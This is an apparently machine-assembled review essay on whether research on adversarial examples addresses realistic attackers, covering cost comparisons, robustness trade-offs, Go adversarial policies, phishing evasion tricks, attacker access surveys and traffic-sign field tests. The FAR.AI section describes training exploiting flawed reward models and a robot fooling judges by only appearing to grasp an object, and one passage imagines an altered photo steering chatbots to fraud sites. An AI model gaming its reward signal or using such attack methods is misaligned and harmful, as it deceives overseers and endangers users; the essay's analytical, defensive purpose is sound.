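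In 2021, a critic could fairly have said that adversarial examples were one of the two largest subjects in safety research and dominated the study of robustness. Musser and colleagues' complaint about a few attack types was closer to the claim about robustness. In 2026, a critic writing about the dangers of advanced AI could say that about a quarter of the conference papers on safety concern attacks and defences. But those papers mostly study jailbreaks and other attacks on language models, so a criticism of research on altered photographs does not automatically apply to them.

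## The argument that perturbation attacks are implausible, and the replies

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that nobody had shown why criminals would use perturbation attacks. Four of the five worked at Google Brain, including Ian Goodfellow, who had co-written the 2014 paper that used small perturbations as a toy problem. They criticised only work that presents defences against small perturbations as a way to improve security. They exempted much of the older research on spam, malware and network intrusion, which dealt with more realistic attackers.

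The argument has five premises:

1. Research that claims to improve security should describe an attacker who could plausibly exist, and name at least one real system that the attacker might target.
2. Nearly all the defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed, well over fifty, assume the standard rules.
3. No real attacker seems to work under those limits.
4. In the examples that the papers do give, the attacker has an easier way to get the same result.
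5. Defences against small changes do little to stop attackers who have more freedom, and they often make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that security is a weak motivation for these defences. They ask researchers either to study realistic attackers or to give some other reason for studying small changes.

### The search for an attacker who must be subtle

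Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service that fitted each of their five settings, to find out which rules real attackers face. They found examples for four of the settings.

| What the attacker may submit | Example | Who else sees or hears it |
|---|---|---|
| Anything at all (unconstrained) | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises faces | Nobody |
| Anything that does a certain job (content-constrained) | A spammer advertises a product, or a criminal sends malware that has to run | The person who gets the spam; nobody needs to look at the malware |
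| Anything that seems genuine (non-suspicious) | A banned visitor walks past a face-recognition camera in disguise | Guards |
| A visible change that keeps the content (content-preserving) | A pirate streams a boxing match, or a harasser posts an intimate picture of someone | Viewers who want to watch the match; other users of the site |
| A change that nobody can detect (indistinguishable) | None found | |

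The last column shows why the final row is empty. An attacker only needs to hide a change completely if someone might compare the altered input with the original and object. People watching a pirated boxing match want the pirate to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture. The guards want to see a real, uncovered face, but they have never seen the visitor without the disguise, so they can't compare the two.

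An attack on a voice assistant is more plausible. Someone could hide a command to unlock the house in a television advertisement so that the people in the room don't notice it. But if the device replies aloud, the attacker gains little by disguising the command.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable change can help an attacker deny the attack or keep using it for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can still try a visible one or start from a different input, and the standard rules forbid both.

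An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no example exists, and Gilmer and colleagues say that one may still emerge. Chatbots that accept pictures might provide one. An attacker could post a holiday photograph with an invisible change that makes any chatbot shown it recommend a fraudulent website. The attacker would have good reason to hide the change, but could choose the photograph, so even here the attacker would have more freedom than the standard rules allow.

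### Stop signs, malware and faces

The altered stop sign is probably the most common example in the defence papers. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash isn't limited to a few pieces of tape. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that the attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking the sign over works in any light and from any angle, and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

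Self-driving cars also have to cope with missing signs when there is no attacker, because signs blow down and some junctions lack signs they should have. Designers must build cars that stay safe when the sign detector fails. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a detector would be better if it resisted tiny changes but missed more ordinary signs.

Malware is a better example in one respect, because malware detectors already face real attackers with money at stake. At least two of the defence papers try to protect neural networks that detect malware, but they assume the attacker starts from a random malicious file and can change only a few of the features the detector measures. Gilmer and colleagues find this implausible, because a criminal can rewrite the whole program as long as it still works. Some viruses already encrypt their harmful part and vary the code that decrypts it. Companies that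 deploy such detectors often assume that a determined attacker can fool the software, and use it for easier jobs such as catching known families of malware.

The defence papers cite a face recognition attack in which someone wears specially made glasses to pass as a person allowed into a restricted area. If a guard is on duty, they can compare the visitor with the picture the system has matched, so the attacker would do better to wear a high-quality mask that fools both the guard and the camera.

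An attack that fools only a machine is at a disadvantage wherever people check the machine's decisions, and this also applies to two less common examples. A driver might alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a misreading can prompt a person to check the photograph. Fake mud, or a spray that overexposes the photograph, would stop the person from reading the plate too. Someone might alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount, but the bank can reverse the payment once a clerk looks at the image, so an ordinary forgery may work better.

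### The cost of an attack

These examples all apply an economic test: an attacker will prefer the method with the lowest cost per success. The cost should include the attacker's time and the risk of getting caught as well as materials. For road signs, it can be written as

cost per fooled car = (one-off cost + number of signs × cost per sign) / number of cars fooled

Gilmer and colleagues do not put numbers on the comparison. The figures below are invented.

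| | Altered sign | Sign knocked over |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost of designing and testing the attack | $4,000 | $0 |
| Cost per sign | $60 | $30 |
| Self-driving cars that pass before someone repairs it | 10 | 10 |
| Share of those cars that miss the sign | 40% | 100% |
| Cost per fooled car, one sign | $1,015 | $3 |
| Cost per fooled car, 100 signs | $25 | $3 |

Attacking more signs spreads the one-off cost, but an altered sign still costs at least $15 per fooled car ($60 / 4). Even if someone published the design for free, knocking the sign over would cost a fifth as much.

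The result depends heavily on how long each attack lasts. Suppose a work crew soon puts the fallen sign back up, but nobody notices the altered one until 1,000 self-driving cars have passed. Each altered sign then fools 400 cars. The cost per fooled car is $10.15 with one altered sign, $2.65 with four and $0.25 with 100, so altering signs becomes the cheaper method at four signs or more.

The altered sign could still be an implausible threat, because the attacker has alternatives besides knocking the sign over, such as tying a leafy branch in front of it. If that costs $30 and hides the sign from 500 cars, it costs $0.06 per fooled car, and it needs no machine learning either. Anyone defending an attack as plausible has to rule out every cheaper method, because a single one is enough to show that the attack is implausible.

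The answer can also depend on the attacker's aim. A fallen sign endangers human drivers too, while the right pattern of tape affects only machines. Someone who wanted to discredit self-driving cars might accept the extra work of an attack that doesn't affect human drivers. The test therefore can't show that altered signs are implausible for every possible attacker, but it does show that a paper needs to say who the attacker is and why the branch wouldn't serve the same purpose.

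### The cost of a defence

Robust models also usually make more mistakes than ordinary models when nobody is attacking. Gilmer and colleagues illustrate this problem with the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard mislabels 6.4% of unaltered images, so this attack would take about 16 tries on average. It would take about 19 against the ordinary model that the leaderboard listed in 2020, which mislabels 5.2%.

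Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, worked out when the extra mistakes are worth it. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. They make two assumptions that favour the robust model: every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and the robust model does as well on attackers' inputs as on any others. If an attack does no more damage than an ordinary mistake, the two models are equally good when

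z = A × p

For a model with 95% accuracy and attackers behind 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. But Bunzel compared robust image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same design and found average accuracy losses of 4 to 14 points. For a robust model to be worth using despite a loss that large, attackers would need to supply about 4 to 15% of the inputs.

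An attack can of course do far more damage than an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank that wrongly approves a loan. An honest customer may give the money back, while a fraudster will have moved it abroad. With the two costs kept separate, their equation gives

cost of an attack / cost of an ordinary mistake = (1 − p) × z / (p × (A − z))

If one input in 1,000 is an attack and making a model robust lowers its accuracy by 4 points, an attack would have to do about 44 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake for the defence to be worthwhile. An attack on a bank might do that much damage, but one on an app that sorts holiday photographs probably wouldn't. The formula leaves out the computing needed for training, and Raff and colleagues say that a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much. They conclude that most companies don't need a robust model.

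Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about part of this, and one subsection gives only his view. He argues that how easily an attacker can exploit a model's errors matters more for security than how many errors it makes. An attacker can find a perturbation in one quick calculation, repeat it at will and often use it on other models, whereas a model's ordinary mistakes may be scattered and hard to predict. He also thinks that assuming an attacker is always present is as unrealistic as assuming one never is. His argument is a good reason not to rank models by ordinary accuracy alone, but he doesn't identify anyone who would use the perturbation.

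### Why security researchers assume a strong attacker

Engineers who wait for criminals to demonstrate an attack may protect their systems too late. Attacks tend to improve, and a method that takes an expert weeks to develop can become a free program that anyone can run. Designers also can't count on keeping a model secret. Gilmer and colleagues themselves quote an older machine-learning security paper by Huang and co-authors, which says secure systems should ideally rely very little on keeping information from attackers.

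On this view, perturbation attacks are worth studying even though today's criminals don't calculate perturbations, because defences tested only against today's methods might fail as soon as criminals learned something new. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner similarly thought it meaningless to limit an attacker's computing power artificially. Many defences looked strong until someone attacked them properly, which supports their case.

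This reply works well for some of the standard rules and badly for others. White-box tests assume that the attacker knows every weight in the model, which is a very cautious assumption. But the limit on the size of the change assumes a very weak attacker, who cannot crop the picture, rotate it or choose another one. A cautious engineer should want to drop that limit rather than design a defence that relies on it.

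Small changes still matter, because an attacker who can do anything can also make a small change. Resistance to them is therefore necessary for complete security, but it is far from sufficient. The best defence for handwritten digits failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues ignored the size limit on changes.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that the assumption of a strong attacker has done harm. Two of them, Kevin Eykholt and Amir Rahmati, co-wrote the paper on altered stop signs that Gilmer and colleagues criticise. The 2024 paper says that reviewers accept attacks with generous assumptions but expect defences to be almost perfect and to work on the model alone. All 31 defences against adversarial examples in a widely available software toolbox from IBM either filter the model's inputs or change the model. None uses the rest of the system,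 such as a log that would reveal someone sending thousands of strange queries.

One of their examples, from a paper at a leading security conference in 2023, is an attack on a model that a hospital uses to flag suspicious requests for patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to look at a patient's records without permission, and who makes extra requests so that the forbidden one looks normal. To plan these requests, the attacker needs full knowledge of the model and a record of who has looked at which files.

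With only part of that record, the attack still hid the forbidden request 70% of the time, though the extra requests themselves escaped notice only 25% of the time. Eykholt and colleagues assume that part is 30% of the hospital's requests, or about 24,700 in an average week. They estimate that a doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know about 140 of those requests and would have to work out the rest. Someone in the IT department could get the whole record, but could probably also bypass the model.

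The hospital attack fails the economic test for a different reason from the stop sign attack. The final step may be the best one available, but the earlier steps are so hard that anyone who could complete them would no longer need it. Huang and co-authors had also warned that researchers' conclusions may be too pessimistic if they give the attacker an unrealistic amount of information. Assuming a strong attacker is therefore a good rule for testing whether a defence works, but it can't establish that the attack is a plausible threat.

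### Perturbations as an unsolved research problem

Another reply defends the research without claiming that anyone will carry out these attacks. Catherine Olsson, whom Gilmer and colleagues thank for her comments on their paper, distinguishes between an unsolved research problem and a real-world threat. Researchers often study a problem under simplifying assumptions they know to be false, because the answer may help with a harder problem later. Olsson thinks machine learning experts usually understand this about perturbations, while journalists and policymakers often don't. A commenter on her post was less sure that researchers see it this way, but thought some might, and might describe the problem as a threat only because they believe they must to get published.

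On this view, a perturbation is a counterexample. Suppose a company claims that if its model labels a picture correctly, it will also correctly label any other picture that looks the same to a person. A single altered photograph that the model mislabels refutes the claim, whether or not anyone could profit from the alteration. Similarly, a mathematician can disprove a conjecture with one strange number without showing that the number will ever come up in practice.

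In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini presents a picture that a model labels a tabby cat with 88% confidence, and a version altered so slightly that people see no difference, which the model labels guacamole with 99% confidence. He says this is not a real threat, but he thinks it matters because it shows how easily someone can make any machine-learning model behave badly.

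Carlini also argues that an adversary gives a good estimate of the worst case. If someone trying to make a model fail can't, the model is unlikely to fail by accident. This is sound as long as the adversary can make any change that could happen by accident. Testing a model against an adversary limited to tiny changes doesn't show how it will handle fog or a new kind of road sign.

Perturbations are also a test of how well researchers can check their own claims. In the same talk, Carlini examines a defence that had appeared at a top security conference. The model had 92% accuracy on ordinary images, but when its creators attacked it with their own code, accuracy rose to 100% on the images tested. An attack should lower accuracy, so this one must have been changing the images in the wrong direction. Carlini reversed the direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

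The mistake is worrying because defending against small image changes is the problem that researchers in the field understand best. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether such a defence works, but that nobody knows how to do this for a language model. No formula defines when an answer helps someone build a bomb, and text doesn't allow the smooth adjustments that make images easy to attack. If reviewers miss a one-character error in work on images, they will probably miss worse errors in work on language models.

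Gilmer and colleagues do not dispute any of this. They point out that many papers studied perturbations without mentioning security, some to learn how models generalise and others to compare models with human vision. They say that an error is worth removing however someone found it, and they suggest presenting defences against small changes as contributions to machine learning instead of security. In a footnote, Goodfellow adds that such basic research may have security benefits later.

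Olsson therefore defends perturbation research as science, accepting that the attacks are implausible but denying that this makes the research worthless. Judged as science, though, much of the research may fall short. Carlini (2021), in slides for a talk on attacks that matter, writes that he doesn't care whether a defence is robust, only whether it teaches researchers something new. A defence that raises robust accuracy by half a point with the usual method teaches them very little, and without a plausible attacker it can't be justified by its practical use either.

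### Whether the toy problem carries over to harder ones

Goodfellow's hope of later benefits needs evidence. The 2014 paper expressed a similar hope for its toy problem, but by 2018 Gilmer and colleagues saw little sign that solving it helped with harder problems. The best defences involved training the model on the kind of change used in the test, and they did not seem to help against other kinds.

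Later research found a trade-off between resistance to small pixel changes and resistance to changes such as rotation, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a review of the evidence by FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. If that trade-off is general, progress on the toy problem of small pixel changes could make some of the harder problems worse.

Gilmer and colleagues suggest training a model on some kinds of change that leave a picture's content intact, such as cropping, rotation and new backgrounds, and testing it on others. If a method developed for small perturbations also helped on the unseen kinds, that would support the claim that work on the toy problem carries over. High robust accuracy under the standard rules does not support this claim, because the model has been trained on the same kind of change used in the test.

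### When the attacker is another AI system

The replies so far assume that any attacker is a person. FAR.AI argues that one AI system may exploit another during training, with no human attacker involved. This would make most of the economic test irrelevant, since a training process keeps whatever earns a higher score rather than choosing between methods such as tape and a leafy branch.

The argument begins with how developers train advanced systems. People can't judge every answer a chatbot gives during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would approve of. The reward model scores the chatbot's answers, and training adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores. FAR.AI calls the chatbot the main system and the reward model a helper.

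The helper that scores the chatbot's answers is a machine-learning model, so it probably scores some of them wrongly. If some bad answers get high scores, training will tend to find them and make the chatbot produce more of them. This can happen even if the chatbot doesn't understand what it is doing or want to deceive anyone. The search for higher scores acts as the attacker, and the bad answers that the helper scores highly are the adversarial examples.

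Developers have already met this problem on a small scale. FAR.AI notes that reward models for language give high scores to some gibberish, so developers add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. Human judges can make the same kind of mistake. In one experiment, a robot learned to fool them by only appearing to grasp an object.

FAR.AI rates the risk for several proposed ways of making advanced AI behave as people intend, based on its own judgement rather than measurements. It considers the risk high when the helper's scores directly train the main system. It considers the risk lower when the main system only imitates human examples, because that training doesn't reward fooling a helper. The risk is also lower when developers use the helper only to inspect a finished system. But if they adjust the training and try again after each failed inspection, a system may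 eventually pass by luck.

FAR.AI itself raises most of the objections. People can correct a helper during training if they notice the problem in time. Many mistakes are also harmless. A self-driving car that sometimes circles the block because its reward model misreads a sticker is a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. More capable systems might also become robust without special effort. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that someone solves the problem before AI transforms the economy, and a 35% chance that nobody ever solves it.

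Even if the argument is right, it doesn't justify the standard rules, under which an attacker may change a given input only slightly. A chatbot in training has no such input and can write anything. FAR.AI calls small perturbations a limited threat model and image classification a poor stand-in for the systems it worries about. It describes robustness research as fairly crowded and recommends choosing projects selectively. It is more enthusiastic about ways of training AI that would still work if a helper had weak points. FAR.AI's argument is a strong reason to study adversarial examples in the broad sense, but it supports research on perturbation attacks only if the lessons from that research carry over to the broader problem.

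### Superhuman Go programs and their opponents

The best evidence on whether very capable systems become robust by themselves comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any person. According to FAR.AI, several of whose researchers took part, the team expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit because the game is about withstanding an opponent.

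The attacking program, or adversary, could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but could not see the weights. The adversary won 97% of its games after training with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, yet amateurs could beat it at ordinary Go. It won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo failed to detect this threat, which a novice can learn to avoid. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

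Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations. Each step in this search is called a visit, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play. The adversary could win even when KataGo used 10 million.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions like those in the attack. The second was to have KataGo and an adversary take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third was to build a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the design of KataGo's network caused the weakness.

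All three defended programs lost to newly trained adversaries. The table combines results from Tseng and colleagues with one from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's plain-language account of the same research.

| Defence | Type of new attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
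| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating positions prevented that. The other attacks all used versions of the ring. People hardly notice the differences between these versions and can handle them all about equally well. The defended programs had evidently learned to recognise particular rings but not the general danger.

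The defences partly worked. After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. A fresh adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and they think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. But in the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence. An attacker needs only one attack that works, and the adversary that won 81% of games had used less than 5% as much computing as the defended program.

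These results undermine the hope that capability alone will bring robustness, at least for programs trained mainly by playing against themselves. They are weaker evidence for FAR.AI's larger argument, because the researchers trained the adversaries specifically to beat KataGo, whereas a chatbot is trained to score well on a reward model while staying close to its original behaviour. A Go program also has to choose a move in every position, while a reward model could flag unusual answers for a person to judge.

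The Go attacks don't show that research on perturbation attacks improves security. The Go adversaries could make any legal move, so they weren't restricted to small changes to an input, as perturbation attacks are. In Go, as with images, training on known attacks stopped those attacks, but new ones succeeded. Perturbation research had given good warning of this failure, but it had not produced a defence that worked in Go. Only a result of that kind would justify studying small perturbations on security grounds as well as scientific ones.

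## Which attacks deployed AI systems face

The economic test predicts that attackers will choose the easiest method that works. Companies that criminals target every day can check this against experience. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared a review of security papers with cases from industry. Four of the six researchers worked at companies, including Meta and Norton. They concluded that real attackers mostly rely on simple tricks and guesswork rather than computing gradients, the calculation behind most perturbation attacks.

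### What security papers study

Four leading security conferences published 1,549 papers between 2019 and 2021. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 that dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them.

| Feature | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Focus on attacks rather than defences | 72% |
| Study ways to make a trained model err | 52% |
| Consider only neural networks | 89% |
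| Run their tests on images | 63% |
| Consider malware, phishing or network intrusion | 5% |
| Experiment on a real machine-learning system | 20% |

Criminals attack malware and phishing detectors constantly, yet only four or five of the 88 papers considered such systems. According to Apruzzese and colleagues' conference slides, only three papers gave the attacker's cost in money, and none of the cost measurements included people's time. The review left out machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, so it can't show whether papers there are closer to or further from practice.

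### Spam and phishing

Facebook has four layers of defence, whereas papers on evading spam filters often assume a single model that reads a post and blocks or allows it. The first layer looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as acting much faster than ordinary users. Only the last examines the content. An attacker who wants to try thousands of slightly different pictures on the final model must first get past the layers that detect automation, and attackers usually can't tell which layer blocked them.

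This arrangement defends well against attacks that need many queries. It does less to stop someone who prepares a picture using another model and posts it once from a genuine account. The description comes from people who know the system well, but it isn't a measurement of how much spam gets through.

Evidence about what attackers do comes from a security company whose detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. Among those imitating the 40 most popular targets, its results were uncertain for 9,174, which it passed to human analysts. Two researchers looked through about 4,600 of these pages until they found 100 that could be adversarial examples. The other pages they looked at were unlike anything in the detector's training data.

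Criminals used crude tricks on the 100 pages. They restyled the company's name on 25 of them, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it or other content on 20. Another trick was to leave the logo out, as on 13 pages. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades.

These pages are adversarial examples only in the broad sense, because a blurred logo is easy to see and the criminals built the pages themselves. The case therefore supports the complaint about perturbation attacks, but it also shows that not all adversarial examples are an academic invention.

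Nobody can tell for certain from a finished page whether its creator calculated a perturbation or made a good guess. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The researchers looked only at pages that went to an analyst because the detector was uncertain about them, so they could not have found a phishing page that the detector confidently classified as legitimate. Perturbation attacks can cause such confident errors, as the 2014 experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues showed.

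### What an attack costs

A 2021 competition gives some idea of the work involved in evading a detector. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code so that the pages looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector. The organisers ranked them by how many queries they had sent to the detectors:

| Place | Queries | Last submission |
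|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Day 42 |
| Third | 608 | Day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Not given |

The fourth-place team probably automated its attack, which may have taken little human effort. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used detailed knowledge of how webpages work. They had planned to copy the detectors by sending many queries, but dropped the plan when they saw how few queries the leading team had used.

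Research papers often compare attacks by the number of queries they use. The winning attack used the fewest, but it came 30 days after the third-place attack, which one person developed. That gap exaggerates the difference in effort, because the winners deliberately waited to see how others did. Still, a criminal who pays for skilled labour and can send queries for almost nothing might prefer the fourth-place attack.

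Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, thinks that calculating adversarial examples takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them. He also asks why a company should prioritise this threat when many attacks that are more common already get past its detectors.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studies Gmail, which uses a model to identify file types as part of its malware check. The paper examines how an attack on such a model can weaken or bypass the whole check. A system with many parts is therefore not necessarily safer than its weakest model. Because researchers carried out the attacks, the study is evidence about what criminals could do, not what they have done.

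In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks are impractical because outsiders can't see a detector's gradients and aren't supposed to be able to query it. It also says there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has ever used gradients to escape detection, but it takes this claim from earlier work by Apruzzese and co-authors, not from its own search for such cases.

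### How much access outsiders have

Even a motivated attacker needs some access to the target. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI about what outsiders could see or change in their systems. The table shows how many described a system that gives outsiders the access each attack needs.

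| Attack | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Perturbation attack by someone who knows the weights (white-box) | 4.1% |
| Perturbation attack by someone who doesn't (black-box) | 34.6% |
| Planting a weakness through the training data and exploiting it later | 4.7% |
| Copying a model by collecting its outputs | 35.3% |
| Finding out whether a particular record was in the training data | 37.3% |

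White-box tests thus assume access that outsiders have to only about one system in 24. The figures cover only third parties, so employees and clients may have more access. An attacker may also be able to obtain a similar model, since almost half of the respondents (48.1%) adapt models made by someone else. An attacker who got the original model could prepare adversarial examples on it, hoping they would also work on the adapted one.

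Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that attacks need. In eight of the 11 papers on black-box attacks that they took from an earlier survey, the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range, while 36.5% allowed no queries from outsiders, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a situation that is rare in practice.

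This mismatch is smaller than it seems, because a system that allows a million queries also allows 1,000. About 24% of the systems are open to any of the eight attacks if we count both the respondents who allow more than 1,000 queries and those who set no limit. The figure is uncertain because 19% of respondents did not answer the question.

The attacks may also need more queries than papers report. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent studies claim success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. It finds that black-box attacks are less effective against commercial image-recognition services, and attributes the difference to common mistakes that make the attacks look more efficient than they are.

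Research on data poisoning also often assumes the attacker has a lot of access. Of 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues took from another survey, 13 assumed the attacker could alter 10 to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Only 6.6% of respondents said outsiders could access their training data directly. But some respondents who kept their training set private had collected more than three quarters of it from public sources, where an attacker could have planted poisoned data beforehand.

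The survey provides little evidence about products built on chatbots, because it ran from April to July 2023 and the researchers did not send it to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. They recruited through social media and online communities, so the respondents are not a random sample. Access to a system also does not prove that anyone would attack it. For example, an app that identifies garden plants may accept unlimited photographs, but hardly anyone would profit from making it misidentify a plant.

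### Traffic signs on the road

The dispute over altered stop signs also depends on whether they fool the cars people buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested a wider range of cars and had much less success.

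The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, including one that recognised both. The researchers recreated three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from a camera. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two publicly available AI models. They then drove each car past each altered sign three times.

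The car recognised the sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and model, and missed it every time in the other two.

| Attack | Success against unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that succeeded in the field test |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 attack | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| 2019 attack | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| 2022 attack | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

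Both successful attacks were among the six tested on one car's stop-sign recognition, and both worked every time. The average success rate of 6.7% therefore understates how vulnerable that car was. The published success rates were a poor guide to these results, since the attack with the highest published rate failed on every car.

The researchers found that hiding a sign is difficult partly because three of the four cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. Even when the researchers showed a sign for only one second and then hid it for a minute, these cars still acted as if it were there until they had driven past its position. An attack on such a car therefore has to hide the sign at every moment when the car might detect it.

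Suppose that a car has ten chances to detect a sign and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding it each time. If the chances are independent, the probability that the car never detects the sign is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or 35%

Memory instead helps an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign that isn't there, because a single false detection is enough. A fake sign with a 10% chance of fooling the car on each try has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real tries are not independent, since a sign that fools a camera at 20 metres will probably fool it at 19. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that accounting for memory reduced the success rates of some attacks from a reported 50 to 90%, approximately, to 6.6% or less.

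Memory can't explain all the failed attacks in the field test. All six attacks failed on one car that had no such memory for stop signs, and the car that missed the altered stop signs did have it. The commercial models also differ from the public ones the researchers used to design the stickers, which probably contributed to the failures.

Wang and colleagues ran the test on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles per hour, so the results might differ on a fast road or in rain. They also ran each combination only three times. They estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands. They recorded whether a car displayed the sign to its driver, but not whether it drove dangerously.

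### What incident collections contain

Experiments can show that an attack works, but researchers look at incident reports to learn whether anyone uses it. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They found no real incident that came from a calculated perturbation.

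A keyword search can miss incidents that reporters describe in ordinary language. For example, a news story about people fooling a camera might contain neither term. The search also predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so it can't show how common attacks on chatbots have become.

Counting the entries in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the American nonprofit MITRE, would overstate the number of crimes. Raff and colleagues drew on the catalogue for most of their review of supposedly real-world attacks. Some of these attacks were carried out without malice by academics, against a real product or a realistic imitation of one. Others would not have achieved what a real attacker would plausibly want.

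Some entries do record crimes. In one, two people in China used manipulated images of other people's faces to get past the face recognition of a government tax system, and issued false invoices worth $77 million. The images were adversarial examples in the broad sense, but not small changes to a given picture.

Any collection will also contain too few attacks that are hard to notice. Suppose criminals carry out 10,000 attacks with blurred logos in a year and 1,000 with invisible perturbations. If investigators recognise and report 1% of the blurred logos but only 0.1% of the perturbations, the record will contain 100 blurred logos and one perturbation. Blurred logos would then appear 100 times as common as perturbations, when they are ten times as common. Companies may also keep quiet about attacks they detect, to protect their reputations or to avoid helping other attackers.

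These gaps make it impossible to rule out that a criminal has used a perturbation attack, but they give less reason to think such attacks are common. If criminals used them often, some would probably make mistakes, sell their tools or end up in court, and investigators would learn of the attacks without having to detect the altered input.

The lack of incidents so far is also weak evidence about the future. Berlin says criminals avoid adversarial examples because the tools are expensive to build. That could change if someone released a good free tool or if AI made such software cheaper to write. But confident warnings have been wrong before. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues found nothing in their 2022 cases to suggest this had happened.

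### Attacks on AI and attacks carried out with it

An attack on an AI system makes the system fail or reveal something, whereas an attack carried out with AI may use a system that works exactly as its developers intended. If a fraudster clones a director's voice to get an accountant to transfer money, the target is the accountant and the voice software hasn't failed. Apruzzese and colleagues left such uses out of their study. A count of AI-related crime that includes them is weak evidence of how often attackers fool models.

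The companies that develop language models publish reports on this kind of misuse. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming assistant, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and had threatened to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the attackers it had caught were mostly adding AI to methods they already used.

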